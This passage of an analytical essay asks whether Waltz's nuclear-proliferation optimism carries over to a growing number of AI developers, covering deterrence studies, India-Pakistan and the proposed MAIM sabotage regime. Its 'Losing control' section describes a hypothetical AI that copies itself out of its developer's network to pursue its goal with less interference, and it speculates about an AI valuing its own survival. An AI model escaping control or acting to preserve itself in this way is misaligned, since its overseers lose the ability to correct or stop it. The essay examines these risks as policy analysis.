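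The most disputed condition is the enemy's ability to retaliate. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, ask whether the deterrence that has kept the superpowers from war will survive artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Fearon argues that it will. To disarm a well-prepared nuclear state, an attacker must find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stockpiles more or less at once, in an operation with thousands of steps that nobody can rehearse. The threatened state can add decoys, cut its command systems off from outside networks, or even hide bombs in the attacker's country in advance. His favourite example is North Korea, which has 2% of China's population and a tiny economy but is quite secure against invasion because of its nuclear weapons.

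AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* takes the opposite view. It defends the proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues that states should deter one another's AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. It warns that if only one state had superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost everything), that state might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* is closer to Fearon. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 depended on a deception that could have left the German army encircled. An AGI might identify the best gamble of this kind, but the plan could still fail. The most likely exception is cyber operations, where AI might find and exploit weaknesses far more effectively than people can.

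Fearon has the stronger argument, at least for well-hidden arsenals. If a small chance of losing several cities is enough to deter a leader, then no advantage in AI makes a first strike sensible unless it makes success almost certain. But this assumes that leaders judge the odds correctly. Mueller stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not they are right, so a leader who wrongly thinks a disarming strike would work may not be deterred.

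Smaller attacks are harder to deter. Mueller points out that sabotage and cyberattacks may remain covert, and it is hard to punish an attacker one cannot identify. Waltz argued that no state would risk an anonymous nuclear attack, because none could be sure of remaining unidentified. That argument works when discovery could mean losing a city, but an attacker may accept a modest chance of discovery if the response would be sanctions or a cyberattack. Fighting could also start without anyone deciding to attack. Brundage describes a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides respond to each other so fast that serious fighting begins before anyone can intervene.

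Even where all four conditions hold, most of the caution comes from existing nuclear weapons. Fearon expects AI to provide new ways of harming a distant population, but thinks these would only add to the threat that nuclear states already pose to one another's cities. A new AI developer in the United States or China therefore does little to make the other country more careful. Waltz's argument applies best to a country without nuclear weapons, if AI gave it a new means of retaliation, but nobody has yet shown that AI can do this.

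The argument is weakest when the attacker is not a state. Fearon thinks that states hold back from using biological weapons partly because they fear retaliation and would find it hard to protect their own people. But if AI let anyone design and release a deadly pathogen, he expects more than one of the world's eight billion people would try. Such a person has no country to lose, and may be as indifferent to threats as Hitler was in 1945. The company that supplied the AI can be sued or prosecuted, which may well make it more careful about its customers. But that threat comes from a government and does not grow stronger when another company enters the market.

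### Losing control

Loss of control is not a deliberate act, so the first condition seems to fail. An optimist can still apply it to the developer's earlier decision to train and release a system that might escape. Waltz treated nuclear accidents the same way. He expected new nuclear states to take care of their weapons because a warhead that hit another country by accident could bring retaliation.

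The fourth condition is a bigger problem. Waltz reasoned that a state able to build a bomb could also look after one, since both require expert scientists and engineers. Brundage denies that this reasoning works for AI. In his view, companies know how to build ever more capable systems but not yet how to understand or control them reliably, so the fact that a newcomer has reached the frontier is no evidence that it can control its system.

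According to the Modern War Institute, nuclear weapons require controlling people, while AI requires controlling the weapon as well. Chains of command, locks and treaties work on people, and a warhead can't plan ways around them, but an advanced AI system might. Brundage gives the example of a system with the apparently harmless goal of advancing mathematics, which copies itself out of its developer's network to pursue that goal with less interference. Threatening the developer is then useless, because the developer may be desperate to comply but unable to.

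Threatening the AI system itself might not work, since, as Brundage warns, AI systems may not be deterred from escalation the way people are. A system that valued its own survival might respond to a threat against it. But while Waltz could assume that rulers want to stay in power, anyone relying on such a threat would have to know what the system wanted and what it would count as a loss.

The deterrence specialists in the RAND volume leave this problem out. Fearon says he has no considered view on the emergence of artificial entities with their own agency, which others have listed among AGI's security problems. Mueller sets aside the possibility that AI might take control of military forces and start wars by itself, because he considers it unlikely in the near term and avoidable. Both have good reasons to concentrate on what states do to each other. But Fearon's confidence in nuclear deterrence,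 which seems to me well founded, does not extend to whether deterrence would prevent a loss of control.

### Would self-interest be enough?

An optimist can still argue that AI developers don't need to be threatened to be careful, because a developer that caused an AI catastrophe would be destroyed or at least suffer with everyone else. Waltz wrote that nuclear peace depends less on rulers being rational than on their dislike of running catastrophic risks, and there is no reason to think that people who run AI companies dislike such risks any less.

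I think this is the best argument on the optimist's side. The danger probably does make developers more careful than they would otherwise be, but only if they believe in it. After Hiroshima no leader doubted that a nuclear weapon could destroy a city. No comparable event has demonstrated an AI catastrophe, and informed people disagree about whether one is likely at all. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Brundage thinks that carrying on as now will likely lead to an international crisis or worse, while Kreps sees the main danger in rivals' uncertainty about each other. As noted earlier, AI researchers' estimates of the total risk also vary enormously.

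In the earlier formula, let q now be the developer's own estimate of the chance that its system causes a catastrophe, G what it gains if all goes well, and L what it loses if not. If L is 1,000 times G, a developer who puts the risk at 5% and one who puts it at 70% should both stop. But if L is only ten times G, the threshold for stopping rises to about 9%, so the first developer goes ahead and the second does not. These ratios and estimates are illustrative, but the second ratio may be closer to how many developers see their position. Conquering a province is worth little to a state that may lose its capital as a result, whereas people who build AI often expect it to bring cures for diseases, enormous wealth or a decisive lead over a rival.

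Waltz could say that wide margins of error did not matter, because every plausible estimate of the damage led to the same decision. With AI, the decision can depend on whose estimate one believes. Uncertainty is less likely to deter an AI developer than the attacker in Waltz's argument. The attacker can picture the disaster and is unsure only whether it will follow, while a developer can doubt that a disaster is possible. A developer that holds back may also expect someone else to run the same risk anyway, whereas a state that refrains from attacking escapes the retaliation it feared.

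Brundage believes that countries have a shared interest in avoiding all this, though he says they perceive it poorly. He notes that Washington and Moscow set up their nuclear hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis frightened them. A serious but survivable AI accident might have a similar effect, but no one can plan on that.

Disagreement also becomes more dangerous as the number of developers grows. If each of ten developers has a 10% chance of badly underestimating the danger, independently of the others, there is a 65% chance that at least one will do so.

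Even if self-interest did make every developer careful, that would be a reason to worry less about each one, but not a reason to want more of them. In Waltz's argument, a new nuclear state makes its rivals more careful because it can retaliate against them. A developer that fears being destroyed by its own system has just as much to fear when it is the only developer. A tenth developer doesn't add to that fear, so it gives the other nine no new reason to cut their own risk. They would each have to cut it by about a tenth to keep the total risk from rising.

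## Has the spread of nuclear weapons made war less likely?

Waltz's argument is worth applying to AI only if it holds for nuclear states. Political scientists have tried to check this by comparing how often states with and without nuclear weapons get into crises, skirmishes and wars. Most of them treat each pair of states in each year as one observation. In a nuclear pair, both states have nuclear weapons, while in a mixed pair, as before, only one does.

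### Crises and wars

Asal and Beardsley (2007), in *Proliferation and International Crisis Behavior*, studied crises rather than pairs of states. Using a standard catalogue of crises from the International Crisis Behavior project, they compared the violence of each crisis with the number of nuclear states involved. Crises with a nuclear participant more often ended without violence, and war became still less likely as the number of nuclear participants rose. The pattern held after they controlled for the participants' non-nuclear strength.

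The article won a prize, and PRIO, the Oslo peace research institute, reported the jury's view that the findings support Waltz. Asal and Beardsley were more careful, writing that their findings do not suggest that adding nuclear states to a crisis can prevent war, and do not address the other risks of proliferation. Their caution was justified, because the study begins with crises that have already broken out. If nuclear weapons led governments to start more crises, most of them minor, the average crisis would become less violent while the number of violent ones stayed the same or grew. The study also counts the nuclear states in each crisis rather than in the world, and a tenth nuclear state would take no part in most crises.

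In a second article, *Nuclear weapons as shields*, Beardsley and Asal (2009) studied all international crises from 1945 to 2000 and corrected for two possible sources of selection bias. They still found that opponents of nuclear states held back from violent aggression. But having nuclear weapons had little effect on how often crises occurred, and states with a weapons programme had more crises.

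*Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus, 2009) reported the most striking result for the optimists. It compared pairs of states and found that pairs in which only one state had nuclear weapons were more likely than others to have military disputes and wars. When both states had them, the odds of war fell sharply, though the two sides took more risks in lesser disputes. The findings gave both camps some support, but they favored the optimists because the drop in the odds of war was so large.

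Two other 2009 articles examined factors that a simple comparison of pairs leaves out. Erik Gartzke and Dong-Joon Jo tried to account for the fact that states in tense regions are more likely to build nuclear weapons by modelling that decision as well as its consequences. They concluded that the weapons raise a state's diplomatic standing but have little effect on whether it fights. Michael Horowitz studied the effect of experience with the weapons and concluded that new nuclear states are more prone to disputes than they later become. His conclusion gives some support to Waltz's preference for a slow spread, but it is hard to reconcile with his expectation that newcomers would be as cautious as the old nuclear states from the start.

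### What Bell and Miller changed

Rauchhaus's analysis implied that nuclear pairs were about 2.7 million times less likely to go to war than other pairs. Bell and Miller tried to replicate it in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015). In an earlier account of the work (2013), they wrote that they could reproduce the published results with Rauchhaus's data and code, but that a computational error had inflated the deterrent effect by a factor of several million.

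The raw counts show why any such figure should arouse suspicion. Beiser-McGrath (2020), in *Separation and Rare Events*, tabulated them from Rauchhaus's data:

| | War | No war |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear pairs | 0 | 805 |
| All other pairs | 62 | 454,752 |

Each entry is one pair in one year. The standard method for yes-or-no outcomes compares the odds of war in the two rows. Because there are no wars among nuclear pairs, the fit keeps improving as the estimated odds in the first row approach zero, so the method has no finite answer. Statisticians call this problem separation.

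A common way to handle the absence of wars between nuclear pairs amounts, in a table this simple, to adding half an observation to each cell. Beiser-McGrath showed that this can reverse the result. Half a war in 806 observations is a rate of 0.06%, against 0.01% for everyone else, so nuclear pairs now look several times more likely to go to war. He recommends a different correction, which preserves the direction of the effect in the data. The original result was weak, since such a small adjustment can reverse it.

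The same table also provides little evidence about the effect of nuclear weapons. The other pairs went to war in about one observation out of 7,300. At that rate, we would expect about 0.11 wars in the 805 observations of nuclear pairs, with a 90% chance of none. So even if nuclear weapons had no effect, the record would most likely look the same. For the absence of war to be surprising, comparable pairs without the weapons would have to fight about 27 times as often as the average pair. Bitter rivals may well fight that often, but Britain and France would hardly do so.

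Bell and Miller's second change concerned smaller conflicts. They took into account how much each pair of states had fought before both had nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan, for example, already had a long record of fighting, and ignoring it would mean attributing their earlier hostility to nuclear weapons. Once Bell and Miller allowed for this history, nuclear pairs no longer appeared more likely to fight at low levels.

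Only one of Rauchhaus's four main findings survived:

| | Rauchhaus | Bell and Miller |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear pairs, war | Far less likely | No significant difference |
| Nuclear pairs, lesser conflict | More likely | No significant difference |
| Mixed pairs, war | More likely | Not more likely |
| Mixed pairs, lesser conflict | More likely | More likely |

Bell and Miller think the surviving result arises because states widen their interests after they get nuclear weapons, and so come into conflict with countries they had not fought before. They found little sign of states relying on the weapons for protection while attacking stronger opponents. Their reasoning suggests that an Iranian bomb would lead to disputes with new adversaries in the Gulf or the wider Middle East, rather than to more fighting with Israel, the United States or old enemies such as Iraq.

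In *Does the Bomb Really Embolden*, Suh (2023) questioned even this result, objecting to two of Bell and Miller's choices. They included every pair of states in the world, and they pooled the observations as if the pairs were alike in everything the model left out. Using methods that allow for differences between pairs, Suh found the emboldening effect less robust than they had claimed.

Nuclear weapons may still affect the likelihood of war. When chance alone gives a 90% probability of seeing no wars, no valid test can find a significant reduction, however large the true one is. Bell and Miller removed the best statistical evidence for Waltz's claim, but they did not produce evidence against it. They concluded that proliferation is neither as dangerous nor as stabilising as many theorists have suggested. That is a little stronger than their data support, because a moderate or even fairly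 large effect in either direction could not be detected in them.

### Why better statistics will not solve this

There is less evidence than one would expect from 805 observations. Bailo and Goldsmith (2021), in *No paradox here*, counted 44 pairs of nuclear-armed countries between 1954 and 2010, and 25 of them had no military conflict. Many are allies, such as the United States and France, or have little to fight about, such as China and Israel. Fifty years of peace between Britain and France also can't be counted as fifty separate tests of deterrence, because whatever kept the peace in one year was still there in the next.

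India and Pakistan are at the other extreme. They average 3.54 on Bailo and Goldsmith's scale of conflict, which runs from zero to about six, while nuclear pairs as a whole average 0.25. The two countries account for about 2% of the observations for nuclear pairs but roughly a quarter of the conflict, so any general claim about how nuclear rivals behave depends largely on South Asia.

It is also hard to know what to compare nuclear pairs with. The average conflict score is 0.04 for mixed pairs and 0.01 for pairs with no nuclear weapons, but this difference doesn't show that the weapons cause conflict. Most of the 13,813 non-nuclear pairs are countries that have no dealings worth fighting over, such as Bailo and Goldsmith's example of Tanzania and Turkey. We learn little from comparing pairs like that with a nuclear India and Pakistan.

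Governments that expect to be attacked have more reason to want nuclear weapons, which would make the weapons look more dangerous than they are. This could explain Beardsley and Asal's finding that states with weapons programmes have more crises, though the programmes may also provoke some of the crises. Other biases make the weapons look better at preventing war than they are. Bell and Miller point out that most nuclear states do not border each other, and that a conventional war between great powers would be ruinous even without the bomb. Nobody knows which of these biases is larger.

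Finally, these studies measure conventional conflict, but the worst outcome is nuclear war, and there has been none since 1945. There have been at least two nuclear states for 77 years. If the risk had been a constant 4% a year, the chance of getting through that period without a nuclear war would have been about 4.3%. So the record is evidence against risks much above 4% a year, but it fits an annual risk of 1% or one in a million about equally well, and those would lead to very different policies.

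### The stability–instability paradox

Strategists had expected the combination of fewer wars and riskier skirmishes that Rauchhaus found since the 1960s. They call it the stability–instability paradox. If two states deter each other from nuclear war, each may feel safer about starting a smaller war. Glenn Snyder, the Cold War strategist who did most to formulate the paradox, thought that greater stability in the nuclear balance would reduce stability at lower levels of violence.

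The paradox is a problem for Waltz because it starts from his own premise. He wanted new nuclear states to have forces that could survive an attack, so that no state would be tempted to strike first. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager 2024) presents a model in which an incentive for one side to strike first greatly reduces the probability of conventional war. Secure forces remove that incentive, which also removes some of the fear that stops states from fighting at all. On this view, a government cannot minimize the risks of nuclear war and conventional war at the same time.

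Waltz could reply that a leader can never be sure a small war will stay small. The political scientist Robert Powell built a model around this uncertainty, and Bailo and Goldsmith used the model to work out when the paradox should appear. A state that commits more troops is more likely to win a limited war, but it also raises the risk that the war turns nuclear. The stronger side may therefore hold back part of its army. This helps a weaker state that cares more about the issue, since it can start a fight it would have lost badly in a world without nuclear weapons. If neither side cares much, the added risk makes both less likely to fight.

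To test this, Bailo and Goldsmith used a method called synthetic control to estimate how much two rivals would have fought without nuclear weapons. For each nuclear pair, they combined 17 to 27 other pairs with a similar history of conflict, giving each a different weight, to make an artificial pair. They chose the weights using 21 predictors, such as military strength, trade and distance, so that the artificial pair's record matched the real pair's until both states had the bomb. Any gap between the two records after that is the estimated effect of the weapons.

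Only three pairs of states had a suitable rivalry and enough data from before both had the bomb. India and Pakistan fought more than their artificial counterpart, as the paradox predicts. China and India did not, which also fits Powell's model because neither cared greatly about their disputed border at the time. North Korea and the United States did not either, although the model predicts more conflict there because North Korea is much weaker and has more at stake. Bailo and Goldsmith are cautious about that case because they had only a few years of data after North Korea's first test in 2006. One success in three cases does not establish a general rule, and India and Pakistan were already the example most people had in mind when they argued for the paradox.

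The result may also depend on what counts as conflict. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, argue that earlier studies produced mixed results because they overlooked indirect conflict, in which states fight each other through third parties. When they included it, they found that pairs of nuclear states were significantly more likely to engage in it. If they are right, some of the fighting that nuclear states seem to have avoided took place elsewhere, through third parties.

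### India and Pakistan

Both camps had good reason to treat South Asia as a test. According to Knopf, the early optimists relied heavily on the Cold War, and their critics replied that deterrence would be harder to maintain between neighbours with religious differences and recent wars. India and Pakistan had both, as well as a half-century-old dispute over Kashmir, so if deterrence worked there, it might work almost anywhere.

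India and Pakistan fought a war in 1999, the year after both countries tested nuclear weapons. India tested five devices on 11 and 13 May 1998, and Pakistan claimed six tests by the end of the month. In the spring of 1999, India discovered Pakistani soldiers in mountain positions near the town of Kargil, on its side of the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir. Indian troops and aircraft attacked them for almost two months, until Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, flew to Washington and agreed to withdraw. More than 1,000 soldiers died. The war contradicted a detailed 1998 study of the region, in which Devin Hagerty concluded that nuclear states do not fight wars with each other and that no law in international relations was more ironclad.

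In *The Perils of Proliferation in South Asia*, Sagan (2001) argued that the evidence strongly supported the pessimists. In his account, Pakistan's army planned the operation to achieve tactical surprise and neglected how India and the rest of the world would react. The army also seems to have believed in the paradox. At the height of the fighting, its leaders said there was no chance of a full-scale war, while Sharif said he was trying to avoid a nuclear one. Sagan doubts that the army had fully briefed Sharif. Meanwhile, Pakistan's foreign secretary threatened to use any weapon in the arsenal, and India prepared tanks and artillery for an offensive across the international border.

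Afterwards, India and Pakistan drew opposite lessons. Pakistan's new military government, which had overthrown Sharif that October, said publicly that he had lost his nerve. India's government believed that its threats to escalate had forced Pakistan to withdraw. Sagan feared that in the next crisis each would expect the other to back down.

Optimists point out that India kept its forces on its own side of the Line of Control during the Kargil conflict, even though it had the stronger army and a strong case for striking Pakistan's bases and supply lines. Gerchicoff (2013), in *Restraining Kargil*, argues that nuclear deterrence is the most compelling explanation for the lack of a full-scale war. In later editions of his book with Sagan, Waltz answered that if Kargil counts as a war, the definition of war needs revising. He had a point about scale, though his answer sounds evasive. India and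 Pakistan have not fought a war on the scale of the one in 1971, before either country had the bomb, when India invaded East Pakistan and Pakistan lost half its population as Bangladesh became independent.

The argument therefore depends on why India held back, which specialists dispute. India's army chief at the time, V.P. Malik, later said that the government hoped its restraint would win international support for its case. Paul Kapur, a scholar of South Asian security, accepts this. Sumit Ganguly, another specialist, does not believe that the government held back for the sake of its image, because it had just defied world opinion by testing nuclear weapons and faced an angry public and an election. He attributes the restraint to Pakistan's bomb, as does a summary published by the Rising Powers Initiative. Bailo and Goldsmith conclude that the available evidence cannot decide between the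 two accounts. Both motives could have been at work, and a government that feared nuclear war would still prefer to tell the world that it was being responsible.

The statistics don't help because they depend on whether Kargil counts as a war. It barely passed 1,000 deaths, the usual threshold for a war, and Rauchhaus's table lists no wars between nuclear states. Counting Kargil would give nuclear pairs one war in 805 observations, about nine times the rate for all other pairs.

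India's restraint has also weakened since then. After a series of terrorist attacks in 2001, it mobilised its army but did not attack. In 2016 its soldiers raided across the Line of Control, and in 2019 its aircraft bombed a site near Balakot, in Pakistan proper. The conflict in 2025 went further. In April, gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam in Indian-held Kashmir. India blamed groups based in Pakistan, whose government denied involvement, and on 7 May it struck targets in Pakistan and Pakistani-held Kashmir. The two air forces fought, both countries used drones and missiles, and India hit several Pakistani air bases before a ceasefire on 10 May.

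An optimist can say that the fighting lasted four days, that neither army invaded, and that far fewer people died than at Kargil. The pessimist's evidence is that India struck Pakistani air bases. Sagan warned in 2001 that Indian officers were planning conventional attacks on such bases. He feared that these attacks would damage Pakistan's control over its nuclear weapons and confront it with a choice to "use it or lose it". India has now carried out a limited version of them, and Pakistan did not use nuclear weapons. Neither Waltz nor Sagan would have had to change his mind, because a government did take the risk Sagan described, but taking it once did not lead to disaster.

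India and Pakistan have fought each other repeatedly as nuclear states, with modern weapons, which rules out the strongest form of optimism, that nuclear states never fight each other. Waltz's argument depends only on the weaker claim that nuclear states fight smaller wars than they otherwise would, and everything that has happened in South Asia is consistent with that.

### What a comparable study of AI would need

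A statistical study of whether more AI developers make catastrophe more likely would face the same difficulties, starting with the lack of any catastrophe to count. It would have to count serious but non-catastrophic incidents instead, such as an AI system breaking out of its test environment or helping someone commit a major crime. These have the advantage of being more common than wars, but the results would apply to catastrophe only if the same causes produce both.

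The number of developers would also have to vary. Nuclear researchers can compare thousands of pairs of states, but there is only one world, with one number of frontier developers at any time. That number has changed over the years, but the systems have also become far more capable, so a rise in incidents after a company enters might have nothing to do with the company. Comparing different kinds of AI would help a little. If a dozen companies make systems that write software and only two make systems that design proteins, researchers could compare incidents per developer, though the two fields differ in many other ways.

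AI companies don't enter the field at random, just as states don't decide at random to build a bomb. Companies join when the technology looks profitable or has become easier to copy, and either might change the incident rate by itself. A researcher would want something that keeps developers out for reasons unrelated to how careful they are. Export controls on advanced chips are a candidate, but they mainly affect Chinese companies, which work under different laws and may report fewer of their failures.

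Finally, the study would need a measure of exposure, meaning how much opportunity there was for something to go wrong. Researchers who study war count pairs of countries and years, which is crude because it includes decades when Britain and France were unlikely to fight. Counting AI companies would be cruder still, because one company may run millions of copies of a system with internet access while another is still training its first. Hours of unsupervised operation, weighted by the system's capabilities, would be a better measure, but outsiders would need the companies' records to calculate it. They would also need consistent rules for reporting incidents, since otherwise a new developer that reports honestly would make the world look more dangerous than one that hides everything.

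Even with all this, an effect of the size that matters would be hard to detect. Suppose nine developers each have ten serious incidents a year and a tenth joins them. The yearly total rises from 90 to 100 if nobody becomes more careful, and stays at 90 if everyone becomes just careful enough to offset the newcomer. That difference of ten is about the size of the random variation in a single year's count, so telling the two cases apart with reasonable confidence would take roughly eight years of data from before the tenth developer's arrival and eight from after it. Nothing else that affects the number of incidents could change in that time. The study would also have to record the cause of each incident. If several developers fail because of the same flaw in a shared method, counting those failures separately would exaggerate how much risk each developer adds.

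## Would rivals attack a new nuclear state or AI project before it succeeds?

A country building its first nuclear bomb alarms its rivals before it can retaliate against them, so they may decide to attack while they still safely can. Such a preventive attack, meant to stop a rival from acquiring a new capability, could make the spread of nuclear weapons dangerous even if Waltz is right about how states behave once they are armed.

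Waltz divided a state's transition to nuclear weapons into two stages. In the first, the newcomer clearly has no bomb, so a rival could strike without fearing a nuclear reply. Waltz still expected rivals to hold back, because the newcomer could restart its programme after a limited strike. The attacker would have to be ready to strike repeatedly or occupy the country, and he thought both would be extremely difficult. In the second stage, the newcomer may have a few weapons, so deterrence should already work.

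Sagan answered in *More Will Be Worse*, his chapter of their joint book, that generals may not reason this way. Waltz had argued that soldiers are no keener than civilians to use force in a crisis. Sagan allows that this may be true of military interventions in general, but gives five reasons why officers should favour preventive war in particular:

- Their selection and training lead them to expect war sooner or later and to put less faith in diplomacy, so fighting now can look better than fighting later.
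- They learn to define victory as defeating the enemy, and give less weight to the diplomatic, moral and political costs.
- They prefer offensive operations, which let them follow their own plans under conditions they control.
- They plan one step at a time, so they concentrate on the war and neglect what follows.
- They regard running the post-war world as the politicians' job.

American officers considered preventive war against the Soviet Union in the early Cold War. In August 1953 General Nathan Twining warned his fellow chiefs of staff that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy the United States, and that the country had to be ready for decisions that might mean general war. The following year President Eisenhower heard a briefing on a military study that favoured deliberately starting a war before the Soviet Union had enough thermonuclear weapons to be a real menace. Some civilians,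 including the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann, had similar ideas.

Truman and Eisenhower both rejected preventive nuclear war. In 1950 Truman dismissed the head of the Air War College for advocating it to the press. Eisenhower had no moral objection, but in 1954 he asked a group of officers what they would do with a victory that left starvation and disaster from the Elbe to Vladivostok. This is close to Waltz's point about occupation. Sagan, who does not claim that the United States nearly attacked, worries about countries where officers have more power, such as Pakistan. Its military-led government went to war in 1965 to take Kashmir before India had finished an expected arms build-up.

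### Attacks on nuclear programmes

In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. Most took place during wars already under way. The Allies raided a heavy water plant in German-occupied Norway, Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi sites in 1991. Optimists can reasonably say that nuclear programmes did not cause those wars.

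Israel's two surprise raids are better evidence of what a nuclear programme can provoke. In 1981 its aircraft destroyed Osiraq, an Iraqi research reactor, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. In 2007 Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was building at al-Kibar with North Korean help. Neither raid led to a war, and few leaders condemned the second.

Optimists take this as a sign that preventive attacks rarely escalate. But the attacks that took place make preventive strikes look safer than they would be if governments used them more freely, because governments are more likely to attack where they expect little retaliation. The United States held back from bombing China's nuclear facilities in the early 1960s and North Korea's in 1994 partly because officials thought the military consequences would be too severe. In the 1980s Indira Gandhi approved a plan to attack Pakistan's enrichment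 plant at Kahuta and then called it off at the last minute. Fuhrmann thinks war was possible, and perhaps likely, if the attack had gone ahead.

The record also doesn't fully fit Sagan's explanation, which emphasises military bias. Elected civilians, Menachem Begin and Ehud Olmert, led Israel during its two raids, and President Kennedy seriously considered attacking China's programme. Military bias may add to the danger, but a frightened civilian government can decide on a preventive attack without it. According to Fuhrmann, such attacks are more likely when the two countries have fought before and the target is authoritarian. Inspections do not always prevent an attack. Iraq's Osiraq reactor was under international safeguards, but Israel didn't believe that Iraq's intentions were peaceful and bombed it.

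Waltz was more accurate about the second stage, but he overstated his case when he called attacks on states that may have nuclear weapons hard to imagine. The Soviet Union seriously considered striking China's nuclear facilities in 1969, five years after China's first test. The Politburo did not approve the plan, at least partly because the United States had put its nuclear forces on alert. Iraq fired missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991, but it was already at war, and the missiles missed by a wide margin.

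Iran has since become the largest test. Fuhrmann warned in 2012 that Iran would be harder to attack than Iraq or Syria, because it had about six important nuclear sites and they had one each. On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities and killing its commanders and nuclear scientists. The United States struck the sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June, and a ceasefire followed two days later. About a thousand Iranians and some thirty Israelis died. An early American intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran's programme at a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who months later still could not verify the whereabouts of about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. How long the strikes delayed an Iranian bomb depends on what happened to that material.

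The United States and Israel attacked again at the end of February 2026. This much larger war killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. The attackers had other aims besides the nuclear programme, so the war is not a pure case of preventive attack. Still, Waltz was right that a limited strike might have to be repeated, but wrong to expect this to deter attackers. The war also makes it much harder to argue that attacks on nuclear programmes stay small.

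### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks and colleagues expect governments to treat a rival's most advanced AI project in a similar way. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear states can each destroy the other even after being attacked. A state close to building superintelligence may become able to dominate its rivals, or it may lose control of the system and endanger everyone, so its rivals have reason to stop the project either way. They could begin with spying and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and strikes on data centres, and finally threaten targets unconnected with AI. A government that foresees these responses should be deterred from trying to build superintelligence.

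Despite its name, MAIM is closer to past efforts to stop nuclear programmes than to mutual assured destruction. Replying to critics in AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja explain that mutual assured destruction relies on retaliation after an attack, while MAIM disables a project before it becomes dangerous. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Osiraq and Natanz are therefore the better precedents, and they are discouraging for deterrence. Iran kept enriching uranium for years under open threats of attack, and the attackers eventually had to carry out their threats.

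For MAIM to do better, governments have to detect a dangerous project, make clear what they will not accept, and be able to stop the project without causing a wider war.

Detection is the easiest of these, at least while frontier AI needs enormous data centres that are hard to conceal. Wildeford and Delaney object in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that developers might hide the work or spread it over many places, and that a rival might see the project without being able to tell how dangerous it is. The second objection is stronger. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, an institute that favours halting advanced AI development, points out that even the developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and a foreign intelligence service would have to judge this from a distance.

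Hendrycks and colleagues hope the threat of sabotage would persuade states to accept inspections. MIRI calls this circular, since a state needs information from inspections to know when its threat is justified. A government could begin with cruder evidence, such as the size of a data centre, but it would then also threaten many ordinary commercial projects. Israel's distrust of the safeguards at Osiraq also suggests that rivals may not believe the inspectors.

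The trigger for an attack is harder to define. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people and each generation designs the next. Critics reply that developers will automate their research gradually, leaving no obvious moment to object. MIRI adds that a rival who waited for full automation would have very little time to respond, though Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections of months or years before a recursion produced superintelligence.

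Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that threats can work without a precise limit. The United States has never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack on its infrastructure must be to bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has brought down its power grid. But everyone would notice if the grid went down, whereas AI rivals may disagree about whether anything has happened. One may consider a development a routine product update while the other considers it a bid for world domination.

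### Stopping a project without starting a war

Sabotage also has to do enough damage. MIRI doubts that it would, because developers can restore earlier versions of their work and move it elsewhere. In the exercises its analyst had seen, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, but both sides continued at a slower pace. He acknowledges that the sample is small.

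A delay can still be worthwhile for the attacker, especially if it provides time to negotiate. But it may be too weak a threat to deter anyone. Suppose that a project costs C, that success would be worth V, and that sabotage stops it with probability s. If the developer risks losing only the project, the attempt is worth making whenever

(1 − s)V > C

If success is worth 100 times the cost of the attempt, sabotage must work more than 99% of the time to deter it. A 0.1% chance of nuclear retaliation can be enough to deter, as in the earlier example, because the threatened loss is far greater than the gain. Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at RAND similarly argue that under MAIM, a state loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged, so it may as well go ahead.

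Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence altogether. It could steer a state away from the riskiest methods and force it to spend money on protecting its data centres. If the state continued anyway, its rivals would have good evidence of its intentions and could take stronger measures. This is a reasonable answer, but the stronger measures include attacks on targets outside the AI project, and those attacks make a wider war likely.

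Apart from Iraq's missile attack on Dimona, the attacks described above hit countries that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. The United States and China both can, so the nuclear record gives little reason to expect that either would attack the other's AI project. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the American government said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China might prefer the risk of being dominated later to the risk of nuclear war now. In Waltz's terms, the two main AI powers are already in the second stage of the transition, though neither has built superintelligence.

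A government would attack anyway only if it believed that its nuclear weapons were about to stop protecting it. If Fearon is right that well-hidden arsenals will survive advanced AI, governments have much less reason to attack. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, treats MAIM as an example of hype about military AI. Officials who agree with her are unlikely to start a war over a data centre, so they probably won't deter anyone from building one.

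In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would delay the American project by at least six months through sabotage or attack, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that MAIM works as described, and the same estimates imply a 17% chance that China sabotages or attacks the project and the United States does not back down. In some of those latter cases, the United States would quietly continue its work in better-protected data centres, but they also include the most dangerous outcomes. These are one analyst's guesses, but they show that MAIM can fail by provoking a conflict as well as by being ignored.

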